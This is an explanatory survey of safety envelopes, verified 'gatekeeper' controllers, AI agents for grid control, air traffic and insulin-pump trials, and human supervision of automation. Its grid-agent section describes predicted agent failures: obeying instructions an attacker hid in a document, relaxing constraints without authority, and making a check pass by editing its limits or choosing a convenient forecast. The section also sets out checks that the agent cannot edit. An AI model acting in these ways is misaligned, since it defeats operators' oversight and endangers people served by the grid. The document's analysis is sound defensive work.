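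Stopping also does unusually little harm in this example, because the platform only has to tolerate some propaganda until someone has investigated. Manheim calls the approach a stop-gap and knew of no existing system of this kind in 2018. *VLM-CASE*, a later, similar system, adjusts a car's envelope to the road surface, but a model makes the adjustments, and the design was tested in simulation. Manheim also suggests that a regulator or an industry consortium could run the envelope, since it is separate from the system it limits.

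### The gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach meant to give much stronger assurance than a change detector can. It has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The world model serves as a digital twin, and the specification can include both an envelope and a risk threshold.

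ARIA, a UK government research funder, set up a £59 million programme to build such a system. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), calls the system a gatekeeper. AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit the world model. One possible specification limits the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Other AI models would then search for a *proof certificate*, a record that lets a simple program check the proof. The barrier functions used in safety filters can serve as such certificates.

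Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof. People would therefore not have to understand the proof or trust the AI that found it, and the auditors could concentrate on the world model and the specification, which cannot be checked by proof.

The plan also includes a runtime monitor that compares the sensor data with the assumptions behind the proof. If they no longer match, a backup controller takes over, as in Simplex.

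Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for what a wrong model does to the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a controller that acts 20 times a second, with ε at one in a million, this gives a lower bound of 93 percent after an hour and 18 percent after a day. The true figures may be higher, because many modelling errors do no harm, but the guarantee can still weaken quickly in a long-running system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising the system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. Hourly renewal helps only if someone, or some test, also checks the model against new data, because proving the same theorem from the same model 24 times leaves the daily figure at 18 percent.

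Critics of the approach doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For example, the model need not predict what a person will do, if the verifier can show that the plan is safe for every behaviour in a wide set. They add that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer written assumptions that a regulator can challenge. But a road test exposes a car to hazards that nobody thought to write down, so it can reveal errors in the model that a proof based on that model would miss.

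Their other reply is that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This reply seems weaker, because the AI has to predict only what matters to its own plan, while the verifier's model has to cover every effect that could violate the specification.

### From power grids to firewalls

Dalrymple's plan set two tests for the gatekeeper. First, a learned controller with a proven safety bound would have to outperform uncertified controllers in simulation. Then an organisation would have to use a gatekeeper in production, perhaps to balance an electricity grid. By April 2025, ARIA had chosen nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

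The programme then changed direction. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, reports that the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first area of application. It also describes timely international agreement on using gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that ARIA dropped a planned second round of physical applications and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. The existing application teams will finish their work. One of them interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. This is useful groundwork, but the team does not yet have a controller in operation.

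In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the £18 million had lost much of its purpose because general AI models would soon have many of the required abilities. ARIA had also hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that they had done so. This second reason is more damaging to the original idea, because a gatekeeper protects the public only from systems that people choose to run behind one. The change is therefore evidence about whether gatekeepers would be adopted. No one has yet tested whether a gatekeeper can safely control a physical system, and the cancelled round was the most obvious opportunity to find out. Ammann keeps a certified combination of main controller, monitor and backup as a later aim, but the programme ends in late 2027.

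Cybersecurity is an easier place to start. ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026) argues that engineers can in principle describe everything an attacker can do to a program over a network, because the attacker can only send it data. Nobody can describe a power grid's weather and customers so completely. The call also cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which control software with formal proofs withstood expert attackers on vehicles including a helicopter with people on board. That is the best evidence from outside a simulator for any part of the gatekeeper, but it concerns resistance to intrusion and does not show that a world model can predict the physical effects of a learned controller's actions.

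Proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The call gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or about 340 lines per person per year. AI is rapidly reducing this work. In a 2025 test, general-purpose models wrote verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language and 27 percent in another.

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the main source of error. ARIA's call sets aside one week in every eight for an independent team to attack the verified software, because a specification may be incomplete and its assumptions may fail in use. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a design in which software agents must prove that their actions obey a contract. It cites studies that traced failures of verified systems to their specifications and to their interactions with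 unverified components. It also distinguishes proof that an agent obeys the contract from evidence that obeying it is safe. A gatekeeper for a power grid would need both, and AI provers mainly help with the proof.

### An agent in the control room

Grid control rooms already use software to calculate how much each power station should generate, but human dispatchers decide which problem the software should solve. They also gather the data, deal with cases that have no solution, turn the answer into a sequence of switching orders and negotiate with other companies. In *A-CPES*, a framework for energy systems, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider giving this whole job to an AI agent. They expect wind and solar power to add work faster than the number of licensed dispatchers can grow. The agent would not handle protection or other controls that act within milliseconds to seconds, so the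 case for using it rests mostly on the number of decisions, not their speed.

Zhang and colleagues describe five modes, which differ in where the agent's output takes effect without a person in between.

| Mode | Where the output takes effect | What people do | Pace and examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Nowhere | Read the results | Any pace |
| Advisory | Operating plans | Approve every plan | Hours to days: next-day schedules, planned outages |
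| Approval | Control-room models and plans | Check selected stages | Minutes to hours: rescheduling during the day |
| Envelope | Physical equipment | Set an envelope and respond if the agent leaves it | Seconds to minutes: voltage control, batteries |
| Negotiation | Agreements with other companies | Audit afterwards | Each settlement period: pooled small generators |

They choose among the modes by three criteria: how much information a decision needs from different parts of the system, how irreversible a mistake would be, and how long people have to react. Rescheduling during the day needs a lot of information, but the next cycle can partly correct a mistake and people have a few minutes to respond, so they recommend the approval mode. In the advisory mode, someone would have to read and understand a new plan every fifteen minutes.

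The criteria give no clear answer when a decision is both irreversible and urgent. They also fit the negotiation mode badly. Nobody can withdraw a signed agreement, so it would seem to need a check before signing, but people audit it only afterwards. A quota on the agent's commitments limits the damage but does not prevent a bad agreement within the quota.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a company can't usefully adopt only part of the agent. Without the ability to pose problems, for instance, the agent would be "an expensive dashboard". This argument seems too strong, because dispatchers could benefit from well-sourced advice even if they carried out every order themselves.

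At present, control rooms authorise individual actions, such as an order or a setting. Under the framework, authorisation would instead cover a goal, the types of problem the agent may pose, the constraints it may relax, a quota of commitments and a *trajectory envelope*. This envelope covers every state the grid passes through, because an agent could overload a line during switching and still reach a safe final arrangement.

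That overload is one of eight failures that Zhang and colleagues predict. The agent might also carry data across the barrier between the control and office networks, or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. It might relax a constraint without permission, or choose a digital twin too crude for the decision. It might promise the same battery to two buyers, or accumulate unapproved working habits in its memory. It might also be given autonomy because it performed well in ordinary conditions, and then have to use that autonomy in rare ones. Zhang and colleagues present these as predictions that experience could refute, because the few existing prototypes act only on simulators.

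### Earning autonomy in rare conditions

The framework has six levels of autonomy, from A0 (no agent) to A5. At A1 the agent can only retrieve information, and at A2 it can also give advice. At A3 it can pose problems and relax approved constraints but not carry out the results. At A4 it can act within a trajectory envelope, and at A5 it also has the full authorisation, under supervision. A4 and A5 also require regular drills in which staff take over from the agent.

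To move up, the agent needs evidence from rare conditions, and hours of trouble-free running don't count. An agent that reschedules a grid every 15 minutes completes 2,880 cycles in 30 days. If all go well, and the cycles are independent and alike, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. But the agent's judgement matters most when a cycle has no feasible solution, and if that happens once in 500 cycles, the trial will include only about six such cases. Even if the agent handles all six correctly, its failure rate in such cases could still be as high as 39 percent at the same confidence level.

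Waiting for 100 cases would take about a year and a half, so operators would have to create most of them in simulators or drills. The evidence would then depend on how realistic the simulations were.

Zhang and colleagues also require a new assessment whenever the agent's memory or tools change, because the changed agent is not the one that passed. But they want its memory to accumulate experience across sessions, which would invalidate the assessment almost continuously. One solution is to freeze the memory between reviews and have people approve new entries in batches, in the slow loop. The agent would then learn more slowly, which would remove some of the benefit Zhang and colleagues expect from its memory.

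### When the agent changes the limit

The central objection in *A-CPES* is that ordinary safety checks can't contain an agent that writes its own problems. If a problem has no solution, the agent may relax a constraint. The check then uses the relaxed version as its baseline, so it finds no violation.

As an example, a town needs 260 megawatts. Two power lines can bring in 100 megawatts each and a local generator can supply 50, which leaves the town 10 short. The agent raises each line's limit to 105 in the problem it gives the software, and the software finds a solution. A filter that reads its limits from that problem approves the solution because 105 is within the limit, while a filter with its own stored limit of 100 rejects it.

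The objection therefore applies only to a filter that takes its limits from the agent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of run-time safety for software agents, calls a check *sound* if the effects it allows never break a fixed safety property, whatever actions the agent proposes. The agent can't change that property by rewriting its problem. Designers can protect a line limit by storing it where the agent has no write access, as they already do with protective relay settings.

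Zhang and colleagues' argument is stronger for constraints that the filter does not contain. Suppose the two lines can carry 110 megawatts each, but an operating rule requires the generator to keep 20 of its 50 megawatts in reserve for emergencies. The town is again 10 megawatts short. If the agent cuts the reserve to 10, the lines carry 220 and the generator supplies 40, all within their physical limits. A filter that checks only the equipment would approve this, even though the agent had no authority to accept the added risk.

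Blocking the agent doesn't solve the original shortage either. If the town keeps using 260 megawatts and the generator supplies 50, the remaining 210 will flow through the two lines even if the filter blocks the agent. Someone has to disconnect customers or accept the overload, so a complete policy must specify which constraint to relax first. It might allow 105 megawatts on each line for 15 minutes, keep the reserve from ever falling below 15 megawatts, and leave disconnecting customers to a dispatcher. Zhang and colleagues' list of permitted relaxations would contain rules like these, and their proposed safety layer would check each problem the agent poses and whether the agent is authorized to pose it.

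That layer can't replace the filter on actions. The agent could leave every constraint unchanged but make the problem solvable by choosing a forecast of 248 megawatts. The problem would pass the layer's check, but the lines would still overload when the town used 260. The grid therefore needs one check on the problem and another on the physical effects of the agent's actions, with limits that the agent can't edit.

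### Who sets the limits, and what happens when the model is wrong

| | Dynamic safety envelope | Gatekeeper | A-CPES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the limits | The operator, a regulator or an industry consortium | Experts with AI assistance, after the people affected have discussed acceptable risks | Those with authority over the grid; the framework names no particular body |
| When the limits change | After software detects a shift, with human review where needed | When people revise the model or specification, which then needs a new proof | When people issue a new version; changes to memory or tools also trigger a new assessment |
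| If the model is wrong | A missed shift leaves the old limits in force; a detected one can pause the system | The proof no longer applies; the monitor should notice and switch to the backup | The agent may plan an unsafe path; people respond if it leaves the envelope |

The dynamic envelope is the easiest to revise, but its limits have the weakest guarantee. A gatekeeper's limits are harder to change because even a small correction to the world model can invalidate the proof. Faster AI provers could redo the proof quickly enough that the only delay would be the time people need to audit the correction.

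All three need a way to detect when the model is wrong, and each can miss errors that do not show up in the data it monitors. In the town, the control room can compare the flow on each line with the stored limit for that line, whichever digital twin the agent has chosen. It cannot measure tomorrow's demand, so to check the agent's forecast it would need a second one from a source the agent does not control.

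## Simulation tests and controlled trials

Before letting an agent run part of a power grid, an operator would want to know how machines have performed in tests of real-time control. The strongest evidence comes from insulin pumps, because doctors have compared them with human dosing in randomised trials on hundreds of patients. Testing in air traffic control is at a much earlier stage, and agents there have directed only simulated aircraft.

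### The rule of three

Most tests are short, and the failures that matter most are rare. If a machine fails in a proportion p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still fits a clean test, at 95 percent confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same calculation gave the limit of about 0.1 percent for the grid agent's month-long trial. For events that can happen at any moment, n can be a length of time, so after 100 hours without an event, the upper limit on the rate is 3 per 100 hours.

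The rule assumes that the trials are independent and typical of later use, so a hundred hours of tests in quiet traffic are little evidence of how an agent would handle a thunderstorm.

### A twin of the airspace over London

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, develops software agents that do a controller's job. The agents work in a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, where aircraft fly between the busy zones around airports. Pepper, Keane and colleagues built the twin from records of more than 20 million flights, together with flight plans, controllers' instructions and weather data (*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, 2026). A user chooses which of the 32 sectors to simulate. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. When one enters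 a simulated sector, the agent gives it instructions and a flight model calculates its path.

The flight model produces a range of plausible paths because nobody on the ground knows an aircraft's exact weight or how quickly its pilot will respond. It uses a standard set of energy equations for each aircraft type, but replaces the fixed values for speed, thrust and drag with values drawn from distributions fitted to past flights. The twin gives the agents a wind forecast, but not the wind that actually moves the aircraft.

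For Boeing 737-800s descending during one week of real traffic, the average error in descent rate was 566 feet per minute for the twin's most likely path and 1,009 for the standard model. This is a large improvement, but controllers may separate aircraft by as little as 1,000 feet vertically, and an error of 566 feet per minute would use up more than half of that gap in one minute.

Pepper and colleagues also recreated 31 exercises from NATS's course for trainee controllers. They gave the twin the same instructions that trainees had issued and compared its aircraft positions with those in the original exercises at every six-second radar update. Instructors at the college judged that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically would hardly affect which aircraft came into conflict. The average errors were well below both thresholds in all 31 exercises.

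That is good evidence that an agent faces the same exercises as a student, but much weaker evidence about real traffic, because for these exercises the twin uses a separate flight model tuned to imitate NATS's training simulator. The averages can also hide discrepancies for individual aircraft. In a similar check of three exam exercises, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026) found that up to 7.9 percent of the aircraft in an exercise exceeded a threshold. They had to inspect those aircraft by hand to check that no conflict had appeared or vanished.

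Pepper and colleagues do not propose live control. Regulators have published no detailed standards for twins with machine-learned parts, and it is unclear whether to certify the twin and the agent separately or together. The twin does not yet use live radar to learn how a particular aircraft is performing. Its users also have to set up radio failures, airspace incursions and other emergencies by hand. This last limitation seems the most serious, since ordinary traffic records contain few emergencies on which to judge an agent.

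### Agents in a trainee's exam

Carvell and colleagues tested two agents on the simulator exam from NATS's five-month basic course. One, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from controller interviews and training materials. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient paths that satisfy a set of constraints. Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor graded it, and a certified assessor then decided whether its performance was satisfactory.

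In January 2025, Hawk failed all four skills tested. Falcon passed only coordination, which means handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height. By August, a revised Hawk passed coordination, planning and controlling, but failed safety again. Both were judged against the standard expected of a trainee, not the performance of a licensed controller, and the exam did not include speaking to pilots by radio.

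Neither agent let two aircraft get too close, but both failed on safety because the course teaches trainees to *ensure* separation, so that aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. An aircraft climbing towards another's level may be miles away from it, but if it needs one more instruction to stay safe, a radio failure could cause a collision. The assessor noted six occasions when Hawk had not ensured separation. The stored plan in the black-box Simplex architecture follows the same principle.

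A count of violations would not have revealed this problem. Three half-hour exercises without a loss of separation are still consistent with a rate of up to two losses an hour, which no airline would accept. The instructors' grades are more informative because instructors assess the margin behind each instruction. The grades are also fairly consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed as closely about the agents as about the trainees.

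Of the three instruments, only the digital twin had a substantial role, as the test environment. The separation rules acted as an envelope, but Carvell and colleagues describe no separate safety filter or risk policy. A filter might have improved the agents' safety grades, but it would have had to check both the current distance between aircraft and what would happen if the controller went silent.

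According to CANSO, which represents air traffic service providers, the developers of one agent had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent failed partly because of poor long-term planning.

Karp and Iannotta wrote in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the next step would be a shadow trial in 2026. The agent would receive live traffic data through a one-way link and give instructions to copies of the aircraft in the twin, while human controllers directed the real ones. Once the agent and the controllers give different instructions, the simulated traffic diverges from the real traffic, and the comparison then depends on how well the twin predicts. The project is also studying a smaller role for its agents, in which they propose instructions to controllers. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) examines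 how controllers judge the proposals of two agents, Hawk and Falcon.

### Open environments for grids, railways and aircraft

Few researchers can use NATS's data, so many test their agents in public simulators. AI4REALNET, a European project with a budget of about €4 million, uses three: Grid2Op for electricity grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. In each, the agent receives the state of the network and chooses an action, and the simulator calculates what happens next. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, describes 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures and measures how well an agent recovers.

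Simulation lets researchers study rare failures without waiting decades for them to happen, but only the failures that somebody thought to simulate. The project's main comparisons so far also provide little evidence about whether machines can replace people. For example, one agent that learned by imitation outperformed agents that learned by trial and error, but this doesn't show how either kind of agent would compare with an experienced dispatcher.

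The project does not assume that full automation is the goal. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, want AI to improve human decisions without replacing them. They describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission grid operator's control room. It gives staff evidence for and against several options, so they don't simply accept or reject one recommendation. Another component of the project's software, listed by Bessa in *AINETUS*, tries to predict when an agent is about to fail. If it works, it could trigger escalation while a person still has time to respond.

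Tests in BlueSky have also shown that a general model can perform badly in a fast, specialised control loop. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) tested whether language models could keep small drones apart in three traffic scenarios. Without further training, the model had a high rate of near-collisions in all three, and few of its drones completed their flights without one. In the third scenario, a version trained on preferences between actions had the fewest near-collisions between its own drones.

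### How an insulin pump closes the loop

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it. Too little insulin damages the body over years, and too much can cause unconsciousness within hours. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the dose. A system that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, many of them while the patient is asleep. A person could approve any single dose in time, so the reason to automate is the number of decisions.

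Suppose the software predicts that glucose will reach 180 mg/dL in half an hour, after allowing for insulin already in the body. The target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50. The full correction is (180 − 120) / 50, or 1.2 units. If a dose limit allows only 0.5 units per cycle, the pump gives 0.5 and recalculates five minutes later. The limit slows the correction, but it also keeps a dose based on one false reading from lowering glucose by more than 25 mg/dL.

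The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. If glucose is 100 mg/dL and a whole unit has yet to act, the patient is heading for 50, and switching off the pump won't prevent it. Like the car near the wall, the patient is within the limits but outside the safe set, and will need sugar. One version of a device called the *bionic pancreas* can also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

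Most commercial systems are *hybrid*, meaning that the patient and clinician enter settings such as the usual background dose and the amount of insulin needed per gram of carbohydrate, and the patient reports each meal. The bionic pancreas needs only the patient's body weight to start and then adapts its doses. Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, explain that patients can report a meal as usual size, larger or smaller, and can move the glucose target from 120 mg/dL to 110 or 130, but cannot change a dose.

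The device therefore combines simple versions of the three instruments: limits on glucose, a predictive model that adapts to one person, and a target that works as a rough risk policy. Raising the target to 130 reduces the risk of dangerously low glucose in exchange for more high glucose, although nobody has to state either risk as a number.

### Simulated patients before real ones

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a computer simulator, developed by the universities of Virginia and Padova, in place of animal tests of insulin controllers. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes its 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The simulator also models sensor and pump errors. *Diabetes Technology* notes that one day of one patient's treatment takes under two seconds to simulate. At that rate, running all 300 patients for 13 weeks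 would take about 15 hours. Engineers can also test extreme meals and missed doses that no ethics committee would allow in real patients.

The simulator represents a varied population and is not a twin of any particular patient. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions ignored the daily changes in insulin sensitivity that every patient experiences, so an identical meal produced an identical glucose curve at breakfast and dinner. The 2017 version corrected this. An engineer who relied on the earlier versions could have approved a controller that did well in simulation but misjudged breakfast in real patients. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people, and regulators accepted the simulator only as a substitute for animal testing.

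Some newer designs have been tested only in simulation. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes a controller that learns by trial and error and a separate component that limits its doses, much like a safety filter. It was tested on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children. The randomised trials on patients are therefore evidence for more conventional controllers, and they don't show that a filter can make a learned controller safe.

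### What the randomised trials found

Trials usually report *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They also count *severe lows*, episodes in which low glucose impairs a patient's thinking so much that someone else has to help. Patients who choose a new device may differ from those who don't, and random assignment prevents these differences from confounding the results.

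The longest of the three main trials tested Control-IQ, a hybrid system, for six months. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned twice as many patients to the closed loop as to a pump and sensor without it. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 61 to 71 percent with the closed loop and stayed at 59 percent without it.

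*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, by Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, compared a later version of Control-IQ with usual insulin treatment in people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin. The manufacturer ran the trial, according to ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025). Time in range rose from 48 to 64 percent with automation, and a summary by Liu puts the advantage over usual treatment at 14 percentage points.

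| Trial | Patients and length | Comparison group | Time in range | Severe lows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown and colleagues | 168 with type 1, 6 months | Pump and sensor without the closed loop | 71% against 59% | None in either group |
| Russell and colleagues | 326 with type 1, 13 weeks | Usual treatment and a sensor | 11 points higher | 17.7 against 10.8 per 100 person-years |
| Kudva and colleagues | 319 with type 2, 13 weeks | Usual insulin treatment and a sensor | 14 points higher | One, in the automated group |

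The gains are large and consistent. An increase of 11 percentage points in time in range is 2.6 more hours a day. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven Control-IQ trials and found an average gain of 11.75 points. It found no clear reduction in low glucose during the day, so the main daytime benefit was less high glucose.

The comparison groups also used some automation. In the bionic pancreas trial, 30 percent of the patients under usual treatment already had a hybrid closed loop, so the trial partly compared one automated system with another. When Russell and colleagues excluded patients who had used such a system before the trial, the bionic pancreas's advantage in average glucose grew slightly. Patients with the bionic pancreas also received extra meters and instructions for dealing with a failed infusion line. They made 64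 unscheduled clinic visits, about 29 per 100 patients, compared with 11 per 100 in the other group. Automating patients' dosing decisions seems to have given clinics more work.

The trial also tested the fallback. When sensor data were missing, the pump kept delivering a background dose it had learned earlier and made corrections only if the patient entered a blood glucose reading. The pump set doses autonomously about 96 percent of the time but had sensor data only 89 percent of the time, so patients probably relied on this fallback for about six days each over the 13 weeks.

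### Severe lows are too rare for these trials

In the bionic pancreas trial, the rate of severe low blood sugar episodes was 64 percent higher with the device, but this is based on very few events. The rates correspond to about ten episodes in 55 person-years with the device and three in 27 person-years without it. If the events were independent, the device's true rate could be anything from less than half to almost six times the rate under usual treatment. A trial would need nearly 1,900 people in each group for 13 weeks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one recorded.

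A trial with no severe lows can be just as uninformative. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* recorded none among 46 people who used a closed loop for 12 weeks. With only about 11.5 person-years of use, the true rate could be as high as 26 per 100 person-years by the rule of three, well above the rate that looked worrying for the bionic pancreas. Brown and colleagues had about 56 person-years of closed-loop use, which lowers the upper limit to about 5 per 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 per 100 would take 300 person-years without an event, equivalent to following 1,200 people for three months.

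Counts can also mislead in small trials when the groups differ in size. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* summarises a study of children aged two to six in which two severe lows occurred among the 68 children using the closed loop and one among the 34 receiving usual care. The two rates were therefore identical.

In the trials in children, the causes of the rare failures are more useful than their number. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* found that severe low blood sugar was uncommon and was not consistently more frequent with either treatment. Some children developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids when the body has too little insulin. The trials attributed these cases to failed infusion lines or to children not using the device as instructed. The dosing software may not be able to detect a blocked line,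 because the pump reports a dose that never reaches the body. Better predictions would not fix the line, so someone has to notice the problem and replace it.

### Removing the last human input

A hybrid system depends on its user to report meals, and people often misjudge or forget them. In the bionic pancreas trial, patients announced three meals a day on average. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes detecting unannounced meals as one of the hardest remaining problems. Food can raise glucose before a sensor shows a clear rise, and injected insulin then takes time to work, so an announcement lets the controller act sooner than it could from sensor readings alone.

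Full automation has worked better in type 2 diabetes than this might suggest. Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023), in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, gave 26 adults eight weeks of full automation and eight weeks of ordinary treatment, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 66 percent of the time with automation and 32 percent without it, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia. But patients couldn't see their sensor readings during ordinary treatment, so some of the gain may have come from the automated system's access to continuous glucose data rather than from automation itself.

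An earlier trial used the same design in 26 patients on dialysis, with two periods of 20 days. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* reports 53 percent of time in a narrower target range with automation and 38 percent without it. One patient had a severe low during the automated period while the loop was not running. The dosing algorithm did not directly cause it, but the event still matters when deciding whether to adopt the system, because every patient who relies on a closed loop will sometimes be without it. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* adds that most participants spent less time managing their diabetes, a benefit that glucose readings don't measure.

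In type 1 diabetes the evidence is thinner. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a residential camp where 16 adolescents spent three days with full carbohydrate counts, three with rough meal announcements and three with no announcements. Average time in range was between 80 and 83 percent in all three conditions, and no serious adverse events occurred. This is promising, but the test without announcements lasted only 48 person-days, which is too short to rule out a rate of up to 23 serious events per person per year. In 2026, researchers were still running pilot studies of single meals, such as *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026), which tested unannounced breakfasts in adolescents.

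Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten trials and found 22 percentage points more time with normal glucose under automation, but only 436 of the patients used it. The planned COYOTE trial (*Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*) will compare full automation with ordinary treatment in 244 adults for 26 weeks. Both groups will be able to use a glucose sensor, which makes the comparison fairer. Even if nobody in the automated group has severe low blood glucose, the trial could not rule out a rate of up to about 5 episodes per 100 person-years.

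### Learned control of cooling systems

Learned controllers can be tested more safely on cooling systems in buildings and data centres, because temperatures usually change over minutes and an older controller can take over. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Google DeepMind, 2018) describes a system that read thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the most efficient action that satisfied the operators' safety constraints. Its simple risk policy was to discard actions in which it had low confidence. The local control system checked each remaining action before carrying it out, and operators could return to the previous rules at any time.

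DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 percent compared with the period before AI control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported savings of about 9 and 13 percent from live experiments at two commercial facilities. When savings are measured against past energy use, a mild month or a lighter load can make a new controller look better than it is. Switching between the old and new controllers on alternate days removes much of this problem, as long as heat stored in the building on one day has little effect on the next.

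A trial can show energy savings within weeks but may take longer to reveal overheating. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If none causes overheating, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 failures per 100,000 decisions, or about three a year. A trial that ends before the first heatwave gives even less assurance, because it has not tested the controller in the weather most likely to overload the equipment.

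## Experiments and interviews with human supervisors

The insulin trials compared machines with people who chose the doses themselves. The supervisor of a car or a power plant, by contrast, usually watches a machine that rarely fails and steps in when it does. Whether preset limits can replace that supervisor depends on how well people supervise and how well they write limits.

### Bainbridge's ironies

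Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

If designers can fully specify the rules for a decision, a computer applies them faster than a person and takes more variables into account. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task" when the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for these decisions.

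Taking over is also hard because the sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target, and an expert who has only watched for months may do the same. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and a person who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

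Automation can also hide a fault as it develops. In the greenhouse, as a door seal fails, the heater will work harder and keep the temperature steady. The thermometer won't show a problem until the heater is already at full power and can't make up for any more heat loss.

For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response rather than human control, and argues that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

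### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge's claim that people can't watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour comes from Norman Mackworth's laboratory experiments of the 1940s. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that people missed more signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

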